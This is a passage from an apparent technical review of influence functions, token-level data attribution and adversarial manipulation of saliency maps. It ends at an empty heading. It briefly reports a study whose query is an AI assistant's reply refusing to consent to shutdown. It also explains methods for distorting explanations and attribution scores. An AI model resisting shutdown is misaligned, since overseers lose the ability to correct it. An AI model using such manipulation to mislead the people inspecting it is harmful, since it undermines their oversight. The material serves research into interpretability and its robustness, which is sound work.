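Relative influence is an influence score that gives less credit to examples with a large effect on the parameters in general. Combining feature and data attribution often helped, but the best combination for one artifact was among the worst for the other. On the second task, choosing a word at random would have succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time. Feature attribution alone could not have worked on that task, because every word of the second sentence in the test pairs also appeared in the first.

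Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find artifacts planted in film reviews. The students identified 47.0 per cent with the combined method, 31.6 per cent with feature attribution and 3.7 per cent with influential examples alone. They mostly gave up early when they had only influential examples. The study is small, and all these methods need a validation set in which the artifact causes problems.

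Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, do something similar with images. They compute the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of a training image and a test image, then differentiate it with respect to the training image's pixels. The result is a map of the regions that make the training image relevant to that test image. For example, a training photograph of a person with a dog gives different maps for test images of a person and of a dog.

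One convincing example is a classifier trained on pictures of cows and sheep, with a red square in the corner of each sheep picture. It learned to identify sheep by the square, so it often misclassified sheep without one as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard feature attribution method, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test image. It couldn't highlight the square because the test image didn't contain one. The square was highlighted in a map showing which features of the most influential training image accounted for its influence.

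Bacha and George checked the maps numerically by keeping only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, replacing the others with an average value, and taking one more training step on the masked image. Keeping the top 20 per cent of pixels lowered the test loss by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20 per cent raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was statistically clear when up to 60 per cent of the pixels were kept. These results support the maps as a guide to the next training step, but they don't establish what would happen if someone masked the pixels and retrained the model from the start.

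### Tokens in language models

A language model learns from a training text by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The gradient for the text is a sum with one term per token, so the text's influence score is also a sum of token scores. Unlike perturbation influence, token scores require no derivative with respect to the input. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) calculated them for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

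The token scores are easy to misread. Each score depends on earlier tokens through the model's activations (its internal values) and on later ones through the gradients. If the model gathers information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may get a high score even though deleting it would change little. The highlight also falls one token before the one the model is predicting, so if predicting "George" matters in "President George Washington", the highlighted token is "President". Grosse and colleagues found the signs of individual token scores hard to interpret and used the maps mainly to locate the relevant part of a text.

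Other papers define token scores differently. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a token by the difference between the log-probabilities that two updated versions of the model give it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares its token scores with the kind Grosse and colleagues used, and attributes the differences in results largely to the definitions.

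Looking at individual tokens can also improve the ranking of whole documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. Only a few tokens in a document carried the evidence for a fact, and averaging over the whole document obscured it. The usual loss made this worse, because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. This factor is close to zero for a fact the model has learned well.

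Yu and colleagues changed the loss to remove the factor, and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test with a simple product of gradients, counting only the top ten tokens raised the share of correct documents recovered from 1 per cent to 30 per cent. The new loss alone raised it to 35 per cent, and both changes together raised it to 100 per cent. Across several methods, the two changes together raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points.

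This seems to conflict with Koh and Liang's finding that leaving out the same error factor in logistic regression exaggerated the influence of well-fitted examples, but the two teams were probably measuring different things. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing one makes almost no difference, so its leave-one-out effect is small. In a test of where the model learned the fact, all fifty count as sources.

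### Replacing the test example with a concept

The methods so far break up the training example. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues change the other end of the calculation. An influence score normally depends on the loss for one exact response, so it can favour training texts that merely share its wording. They choose a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, and measure how strongly a test input activates it:

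f_v(x_test) = v · a(x_test)

Here a(x_test) is the vector of activations at one layer. The gradient of f_v replaces the gradient of the test loss, and the rest of the formula stays the same apart from the sign. The score estimates how upweighting a training example would change the model's activation along v. The method still needs a test input and still scores whole training examples.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on four data sets, each made up of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how malicious its answers were. On all four data sets, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced malice more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The two methods took about the same time to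 score 1,000 examples, 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions.

The result was less clear on a real collection of assistant conversations, where a much simpler filter did best. This filter takes the dot product of v with each training example's activations and needs no gradients. Training on the 5 per cent of the data that scored safest matched the full data set's score for following instructions, with a malice rating of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. The filter was also 20 times as fast, but it sometimes failed when the harmful training data looked unlike the test questions.

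Fairness influence functions are a form of feature attribution, despite their name. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2023) use them to divide a model's bias among its input features. This method could show that postcodes account for most of a gap in loan approval rates between two groups, but not which past loans led the model to rely on postcodes.

### Inherited weaknesses

Pezeshkpour and colleagues write that their method inherits the known problems of both kinds of attribution, though they did not test this directly. There is good reason to expect it, because a pixel map explains a training image's score whether or not the score is right. If estimation error ranks an irrelevant image first, the map will show which pixels put it there. Taking a derivative can also add error, since a small fluctuation in the score may have a steep slope.

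Experiments support some of this. Bacha and George chose the cosine partly because influence functions often returned outliers and images with a high loss, which explained little about the test image. Their maps were also noisy, as gradient saliency maps often are, until they averaged them over dozens of slightly altered copies of the training image. For language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform relatively poorly across several tasks. If token scores add up to an unreliable total, they are probably unreliable too, but that is an inference from the arithmetic. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that some of the weakness comes from the loss and the averaging, which are easy to change.

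None of these experiments included an adversary who tried to distort the maps, so it is not known whether the joint methods are also vulnerable to manipulation, like the methods they combine. An adversary could alter the training image, the model or, in Concept Influence, the chosen direction. Attacks on ordinary saliency maps may well work on these maps too, since both rely on the same gradients. But the adversary might have to keep both the ranking of the training examples and the map within each one plausible, which could be harder than forging either alone.

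## How accurate influence scores are in neural networks

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small convolutional network that did not meet the method's assumptions, but the predicted changes in test loss still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. Researchers who tried larger networks mostly found much weaker correlations. They disagreed about whether the scores were wrong or comparing them with the actual changes was unfair, and later tests on language models have supported both sides.

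### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that the parameters have reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible. Deep networks usually meet none of these conditions.

A network with more parameters than training examples can fit the data equally well with many different parameter values, and the values it reaches depend on where training starts. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to retrain after removing an example: a warm start, which continues from the trained parameters, and a cold start, which begins again from random ones. In logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, both reach the same parameters. In a neural network they may not, so "the model without this example" can refer to more than one model.

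Engineers also stop training before the minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The training loss then still has a slope.

Finally, the loss may be completely flat in some directions. The Hessian is then singular, meaning it has no inverse. If training has not converged, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the influence formula is undefined under these conditions.

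The usual repair has two parts. One is damping, as in Koh and Liang's experiment. With a damping constant of λ, a direction with curvature h gets a factor of 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h. With λ = 0.01, a perfectly flat direction gets a factor of 100 instead of infinity, while a direction with a curvature of 1 gets 0.99 and hardly changes. A curvature of −0.02 would still come out negative, however. Many implementations therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian:

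G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ

Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G therefore includes the curvature of the loss but not the curvature of the network. Common losses are convex in the outputs, so G never has negative curvature, and G + λI is invertible for any λ > 0.

The repaired formula always gives a number. Whether that number predicts anything is a question for experiments.

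### The fragility dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained it on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers with four measurements each, and compared the influence scores with the results of warm-start retraining. They measured agreement mainly by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

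With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation after damping was 0.508. Widening the single hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Influence scores were also considerably less accurate in networks with eight layers than in shallow ones. The curvature of the loss rose with depth, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate. Using LiSSA to estimate the inverse Hessian reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the error had other causes.

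Basu and colleagues then moved to images. For each network they took the test image with the highest loss, picked the 40 training images with the highest influence on it, and retrained without each. LeNet is an early convolutional network, and VGG and ResNet are families of deeper ones. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
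|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy falls with depth in the weight-decay columns, but weight decay helped less consistently than the Iris result suggested. On CIFAR-10, influence scores were more accurate without it for three of the five networks. Accuracy also depended on the test image. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the correlation was 0.36 for the image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. In a separate experiment with the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images and dropped sharply for training images with low scores.

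Basu and colleagues also tested ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and got correlations below 0.15. But the retraining was unreliable. When they continued training for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. Removing a single image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss that much, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the scores' accuracy.

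Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, and noted that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. Influence scores were more accurate for regularized networks than for unregularized ones, and most accurate for Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each parameter instead of a single value.

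They also objected to using Spearman correlation as the measure of accuracy and warm-start retraining as the standard of comparison. The correlation was about 0.85 for both an Iris network and an MNIST network, but the predicted changes were close to the real ones on Iris and far from them on MNIST. During warm-start retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST. They took the jumps as a sign that the network had left its original minimum, in which case the influence function and the retraining describe different solutions.

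But Epifano and colleagues also got poor correlations in larger networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation, and the Bayesian networks lost their advantage. Their result weakens the claim that depth alone makes the scores inaccurate, but it doesn't show that the method works at the sizes people care about. They concluded that flawed validation leaves no evidence that the scores are inaccurate, though by the same reasoning it also leaves little evidence that they are accurate.

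### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues had already suggested another way to settle the matter. They divided the gap between influence scores and cold-start retraining into five parts:

- the warm-start gap, between retraining from random parameters and retraining from the trained ones
- the proximity gap, which comes from damping, because adding λ to the curvature has the same effect as penalizing any movement away from the trained parameters
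- the non-convergence gap, which comes from stopping training early
- the linearization error, which comes from treating the response to a change in weight as a straight line
- the solver error, which comes from computing the inverse Hessian only approximately

They measured each part on tasks including regression, image classification and language modelling. The three gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy. Linearization and solver error, the only actual errors in the calculation, were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

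Bae and colleagues concluded that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the leave-one-out effect. They named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, f(θ, x) the network's output, and ε the extra weight on example z. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is the Bregman divergence. For a loss ℓ(u, y) that is convex in the output u, it equals

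D(u, u′) = ℓ(u, y) − ℓ(u′, y) − ∇ℓ(u′, y)ᵀ(u − u′)

This is the height of the loss curve at u above its tangent at u′. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two outputs are equal. With squared error, ℓ = (u − y)²/2, it reduces to (u − u′)²/2, which does not depend on the true label y. The first term therefore penalizes the network for departing from its earlier predictions, whether or not they were right. The middle term changes the weight of z, and the last keeps the parameters close to their earlier values.

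When ε = 0, the expression is zero at θˢ and positive everywhere else, so θˢ is its unique minimum even if training stopped early. Its curvature at θˢ is exactly G + λI, because the part that involves the network's own curvature is multiplied by the slope of D, which is zero there. Both requirements of the original derivation now hold, and the same steps give

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as a way to derive influence functions without the unrealistic assumptions of the original derivation.

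The estimate of a mean from 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how far the two targets can differ. Suppose training stopped at 5 instead of reaching the minimum at 4. Deleting the 10 and training to the end would move the estimate to 2, a change of 3, but 1 of that 3 would have occurred even with the 10 kept. Without damping, the PBRF moves by 1.67 and the influence function predicts a move of 1.25.

Now suppose the data contain each number a thousand times. The PBRF and the influence function both give a movement of about 0.00125 for deleting a single 10. Retraining gives about 1.0015, nearly all of it from finishing the training. Something similar probably happened with ImageNet. Bae and colleagues argue that the influence score is more useful than retraining in such cases, because someone asking about one example doesn't want to measure the effect of extra training.

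That argument is persuasive for early stopping but less so for the other two gaps. The PBRF can help someone find mislabelled or unusually influential examples. But a bank that wants to know how its model would perform if it had never bought a credit bureau's records needs the result of real retraining, which the PBRF doesn't provide because it keeps the model close to its old predictions. The PBRF also depends on the damping strength λ, so people who choose different values of λ are estimating different quantities.

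### Scaling up to language models

A large language model has so many parameters that G is far too large to store or invert, even with damping. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues approximated G with EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature).

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which splits G into one block per layer. Within a layer, the weight gradient is the product of the layer's inputs, a, and the gradients at its outputs, g. EK-FAC treats the two as independent and builds the block from the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have a million each, and inverting them is enough to invert the approximate block. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions these matrices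 define but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. The total score is the sum of the layers' scores. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes an implementation in which each layer has its own damping.

Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster at computing the inverse-Hessian product. They measured accuracy against the PBRF, but said they had not tested how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They expected the PBRF to miss large reorganizations of a network, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also scored only some of each model's layers and searched only a fraction of the training text.

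In one of their examples, the query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the model with 52 billion, one top passage came from a novel in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Yet influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the reverse order. The larger model's top passages look like plausible sources, but that is weak evidence, and nobody retrained the model to check.

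### Retraining language models as a test

Such checks are practical with smaller models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the queries that only the model trained on the full data got right, which gave them good reason to think that the removed sentences had taught it the answer. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set.

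The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten contained the construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 per cent, while BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, reached 100 per cent. For facts, the best figures were 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on another. Many of the sentences retrieved for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places.

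Sindlinger and colleagues also compared three approximations. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, did best on all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. Ignoring curvature gave the worst results, and the eigenvalue correction made no clear difference. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A sentence without the construction isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn reflexives. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using 15 grammatical phenomena and five models of 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence that showed it, picked the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus), and retrained from scratch without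 those 60,000.

For every phenomenon and every model, removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing those of another phenomenon. This is the best evidence so far that influence scores in a language model can identify training data that matter. However, the largest losses mostly came from phenomena that the models had never learned well, and the experiment did not test whether the scores rank individual sentences correctly. Dai and colleagues treat the scores as estimates of the PBRF, not as predictions of what retraining would do.

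Luo and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they deleted influential fine-tuning examples or doubled their weight. Doubling the weight of supposedly helpful examples, or deleting supposedly harmful ones, should have made the models decline more unanswerable questions. It sometimes had the opposite effect, even though every run started from the same model and used the same data order. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the influential examples had worked better than rewriting random ones, so the scores carried some information about which examples to change, but they failed to predict the effects of deleting or reweighting examples, which are the only changes the formula covers.

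Both experiments removed about the same share of the data, so that doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason, which neither experiment tests, is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models already pretrained on a lot of other text. Deleting a few fine-tuning examples may change little if a model had already learned when to decline.

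### Correcting the calculation

Some of the error can be avoided by correcting for the curvature lost when an example is deleted. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested their correction for this and proved a limit on how far the sum of a group's corrected scores can be from a full Newton step. The limit grows with the square of the group's size, and it is small when different examples affect the model in different directions.

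In one experiment, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the training set. Ordinary influence functions underestimated this image's effect on the model's prediction, while the corrected version was close. Someone using the ordinary scores to look for planted data could therefore miss the image. But all their experiments fitted a logistic regression, usually to features from a frozen network, so they don't show that the correction works when the whole network is trained.

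Trajectory-based attribution does not assume that training has reached a minimum. It estimates what would have happened if one training step had left out an example, by following the effect through every later step. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each later step multiplies the effect on the parameters by I − ηH. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the effect shrinks by 5 per cent per step, so less than 1 per cent remains after 100 steps. An example that appears late in training can therefore matter much more than an identical one that appears early, and ordinary influence functions cannot detect this difference.

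Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing versions of this method assume plain gradient descent, whereas most modern models train with AdamW, an optimizer that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the true effect of leaving an example out of one step. The Spearman correlations at their highest and lowest learning rates were:

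| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
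| Llama 3.2, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better every time, but even after the largest relative gain, from 0.015 to 0.090, the scores were nearly useless. The learning rate mattered just as much as the formula. Large steps make each straight-line approximation worse, and the errors build up over a long run. Deng and colleagues also estimated the error for each example without retraining, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors. Such estimates would help users decide whether to trust a score.

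### Disagreement between methods

A user who doubts one method's scores and tries another method will often get different results. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models, scoring 1,000 documents for each. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text embeddings, which represent a document's meaning as a list of numbers.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods that used the same kind of information. When the kinds differed, accuracy passed 65 per cent only between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings.

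Influence functions and simple gradient similarity did well on this test, even though the correlation between their full rankings was negligible. Part of the reason may be that the test fits a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight reverses the order. One method's scores can then perfectly predict the other's even if the two methods rank the documents in exactly opposite orders. That could be acceptable to someone who wants to narrow a search with a method that needs less compute, but not to a data seller who is paid by rank.

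### What unreliable scores mean for manipulation

An honest user of influence functions has to choose the damping, the layers, the Hessian approximation and the point in training at which to compute the scores. There is no single standard for these choices in published work. On Iris, for example, Basu and colleagues used damping of 0.001 for the singular Hessian, while Epifano and colleagues used 0.01.

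The choice of damping can decide which data seller gets paid. Suppose that two sellers each supply one helpful training example. Seller A's example affects the model in a direction with a curvature of 1, and seller B's in a direction with a curvature of 0.001. Before the curvature adjustment, the products of their gradients with the test gradient have sizes of 1 and 0.005. With damping of 0.001, A's score has a size of about 1.0 and B's has a size of 2.5, so B ranks first. With damping of 0.01, which is also a reasonable setting, the sizes are 0.99 and 0.45, so A ranks first.

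Whoever computes the scores could try both and report the ranking that favours a friend. This requires no change to the model or the data, unlike the deliberate attacks researchers have since designed. Schoenegger and Roth warn that a person acting in bad faith could likewise choose whichever method supports a desired claim. An auditor who recomputes the scores with other settings will find a different ranking, but she would often find one after an honest calculation too. To show dishonesty, she would need evidence of how the settings were chosen, which is much easier to get if the parties agreed on them before anyone saw a score.

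## Manipulating feature attributions by altering the input

Choosing convenient settings requires control over how the scores are computed, but an outsider who can alter only the input may still be able to manipulate the scores for images. Tiny changes to the pixels can make a network misclassify an image, and they can also distort the explanation without changing the predicted class.

Suppose a network classifies a tissue image as malignant, and a pathologist uses the saliency map to decide which part of the tissue to examine. If someone has altered the image so that the map highlights a different part, she will look in the wrong place. She can't detect the alteration from the prediction, because the prediction is still correct.

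### The search for a perturbation

Let x be the image, F(x) the predicted class, φ(x) the attribution scores, and D a measure of how much two sets of scores differ. The attacker looks for a small change δ, called a perturbation, that solves

maximize D(φ(x), φ(x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and F(x + δ) = F(x)

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see, and the other constraint preserves the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) set up the problem this way in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Their algorithm moves every pixel a small step up or down, whichever increases D, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε. It does this 300 times, then returns the image with the largest D among those that keep the original predicted class. The attacker needs the network's weights to calculate these steps.

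Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search. The resulting images also worked against the original network.

### Moving the highlighted area

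Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the network correctly identified a trailer truck before and after the targeted attack, but the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

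They attacked SqueezeNet, a compact network trained on ImageNet, and their own convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They generated the explanations with gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the class score backwards through the layers and compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference image.

On 512 ImageNet pictures, randomly moving each pixel up or down by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, was enough to leave fewer than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 on average, for all three explanation methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap much further, and they changed the maps significantly even when each pixel could change by at most 2. Integrated gradients was the most robust method.

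The overlap can exaggerate the visible change, because it falls sharply if the highlighted area moves by only a few pixels. Random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so that result is a reason to distrust the scores of individual pixels. The mass-centre attack visibly moved the highlighted area, which is better evidence that an attacker could mislead a viewer.

In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), Chen, Wu and colleagues later used the same kind of attack on integrated gradients. On photographs of flowers, only 8.1 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels were still in the top 1,000 after the attack. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) gives the size of these photographs as 128 by 128 pixels. Two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a picture that size would overlap by about 6 per cent.

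### Matching a chosen explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker control over the whole map. For a target map t, they looked for the δ that minimizes

‖φ(x + δ) − t‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

Here g(x) is the network's full output, and γ sets how much weight the attacker puts on preserving it. Preserving the full output is stricter than preserving only the predicted class, because the probabilities of the other classes must also stay about the same. The formula doesn't explicitly limit the size of δ, so Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the altered images still closely resembled the originals.

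In each run they picked two ImageNet photographs at random, used the explanation of one as the target, and altered the other. For example, a dog picture received the explanation of a cat picture. In another example, the explanation map spelled out a sentence saying it had been manipulated.

They ran 100 such attacks on the VGG-16 network for each of six methods: gradients, gradient × input (which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value), integrated gradients, and three methods that use modified rules to pass signals backwards through the network. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, no predicted class changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. They also tested the gradient method on three other image networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and got comparable results.

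### Why the gradient can turn while the output stays the same

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two features, max(x₁, x₂), which it can compute with a ReLU unit as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so gradient saliency attributes the output entirely to the first feature. Changing each feature by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the output at 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which shifts the entire attribution to the second feature.

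Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) switch in the same way, because the path from the baseline stays on one side of the line x₁ = x₂. The first feature's Shapley value hardly changes, falling from 0.505 to 0.495.

In general, the inputs that share an output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker can move the input along the surface without changing the output, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends. In the example, the contour for an output of 1.00 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), so moving the input by 0.02 around the corner turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

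Curvature measures how quickly the perpendicular turns. A circle with a radius of 0.1 has a curvature of 10, so moving 0.1 along it turns the perpendicular by one radian, or about 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues used curvature to limit how far the gradient can turn between two inputs p and q on the same surface:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

In this formula, n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the largest curvature in the area, and d is the distance along the surface. The constant C depends on the network's weights, and β measures how sharply its units bend. The distance along a curved surface can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images may have very different explanations. The bound applies to networks with softplus units, and only to the gradient method. It is an upper limit, so an attacker may not be able to reach it.

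Ghorbani and colleagues also blamed the large number of pixels. They considered a simple model whose output is a curved function s of a weighted sum, s(w · x). A perturbation δ changes every gradient score by the same proportion, approximately

(w · δ) × s″(w · x) / s′(w · x)

If the attacker moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and its d entries are equal in size, that sum is √d, or 28 for an image with 784 pixel values and 388 for one with 150,528, even though each pixel value moves by ε in both. Consistent with this, the CIFAR-10 maps were more robust than the ImageNet maps.

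However, this simple model doesn't account for the change in rankings, because all its scores grow or shrink together. The perturbation that most changes its explanation is also the one that most changes its prediction. In deeper networks these two perturbations can be at right angles, which lets an attacker change the explanation without changing the prediction.

### Smoothing the explanation

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to reduce β. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the original network for making predictions but computed the explanations from a copy in which they had replaced each ReLU with

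softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt))

With a large β, this is almost the same as ReLU, but with the β of around 1 that they recommend, it bends gently. In the two-feature example, the first feature's gradient score becomes 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂))). Changing the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) lowers this score from 0.99995 to 0.00005 if β is 1,000, but only from 0.5025 to 0.4975 if β is 1.

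The smoothed explanation describes a slightly different network. At (1.00, 0.99) the first feature determines the output, but the smoothed scores give each feature about half the credit. Someone who wants to know which features matter for inputs like this one may prefer the smoothed scores, but they are less faithful to the exact calculation.

SmoothGrad, an existing method that averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an image, has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad is equivalent to softplus smoothing for a one-layer network, given the right kind of noise and enough copies. Softplus smoothing needs only one copy of the image, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

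An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, the manipulated maps resembled their targets much less closely than without smoothing. But they ran most of these attacks for 500 steps, compared with 1,500 for most of the attacks on unsmoothed maps, so longer attacks might have produced closer matches.

### Shifting every input by a constant

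An explanation can also change when the network's calculation is effectively the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant m to every input and subtracted w · m from the bias (the constant term) of each first-layer unit, where w is the unit's weights. The two changes cancel, so the new network has the same output and gradient for each shifted input as the old network had for the original. They argued that a reliable explanation should also stay the same, a requirement they called input invariance.

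For example, suppose a network has one input pixel, a weight of 2 and no bias. A pixel value of 0.5 gives an output of 1, and gradient × input gives the pixel a score of 1. If the pixel scale is shifted from 0–1 to −1–0 and the bias is set to 2, the same pixel has a value of −0.5 and the output is still 1, but the pixel's score is −1.

Kindermans and colleagues made this shift on MNIST. Gradient maps didn't change, but gradient × input maps did. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was zero but not when it was a black image. Zero means black on the first scale and white on the second, so with a zero baseline the method compares the digit with a different picture on each scale. The fault probably lies in the choice of baseline rather than in the method.

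Kindermans and colleagues then used a hand-drawn cat as the shift. The cat appeared in the explanations of a handwritten digit produced by gradient × input and by integrated gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution was not affected, because it takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift doesn't change. Normalizing the data first would undo this shift for many of the other methods, but they warn that it would not protect against every transformation.

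A person would notice a cat on top of a digit, but a similar manipulation of an audio or language model might be much harder to spot. The attacker would also have to change the network's biases, which someone who can only submit inputs cannot do. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses adversarial training to alter the explanations, which changes the model much more than altering its biases does.

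### Is a changed explanation wrong?

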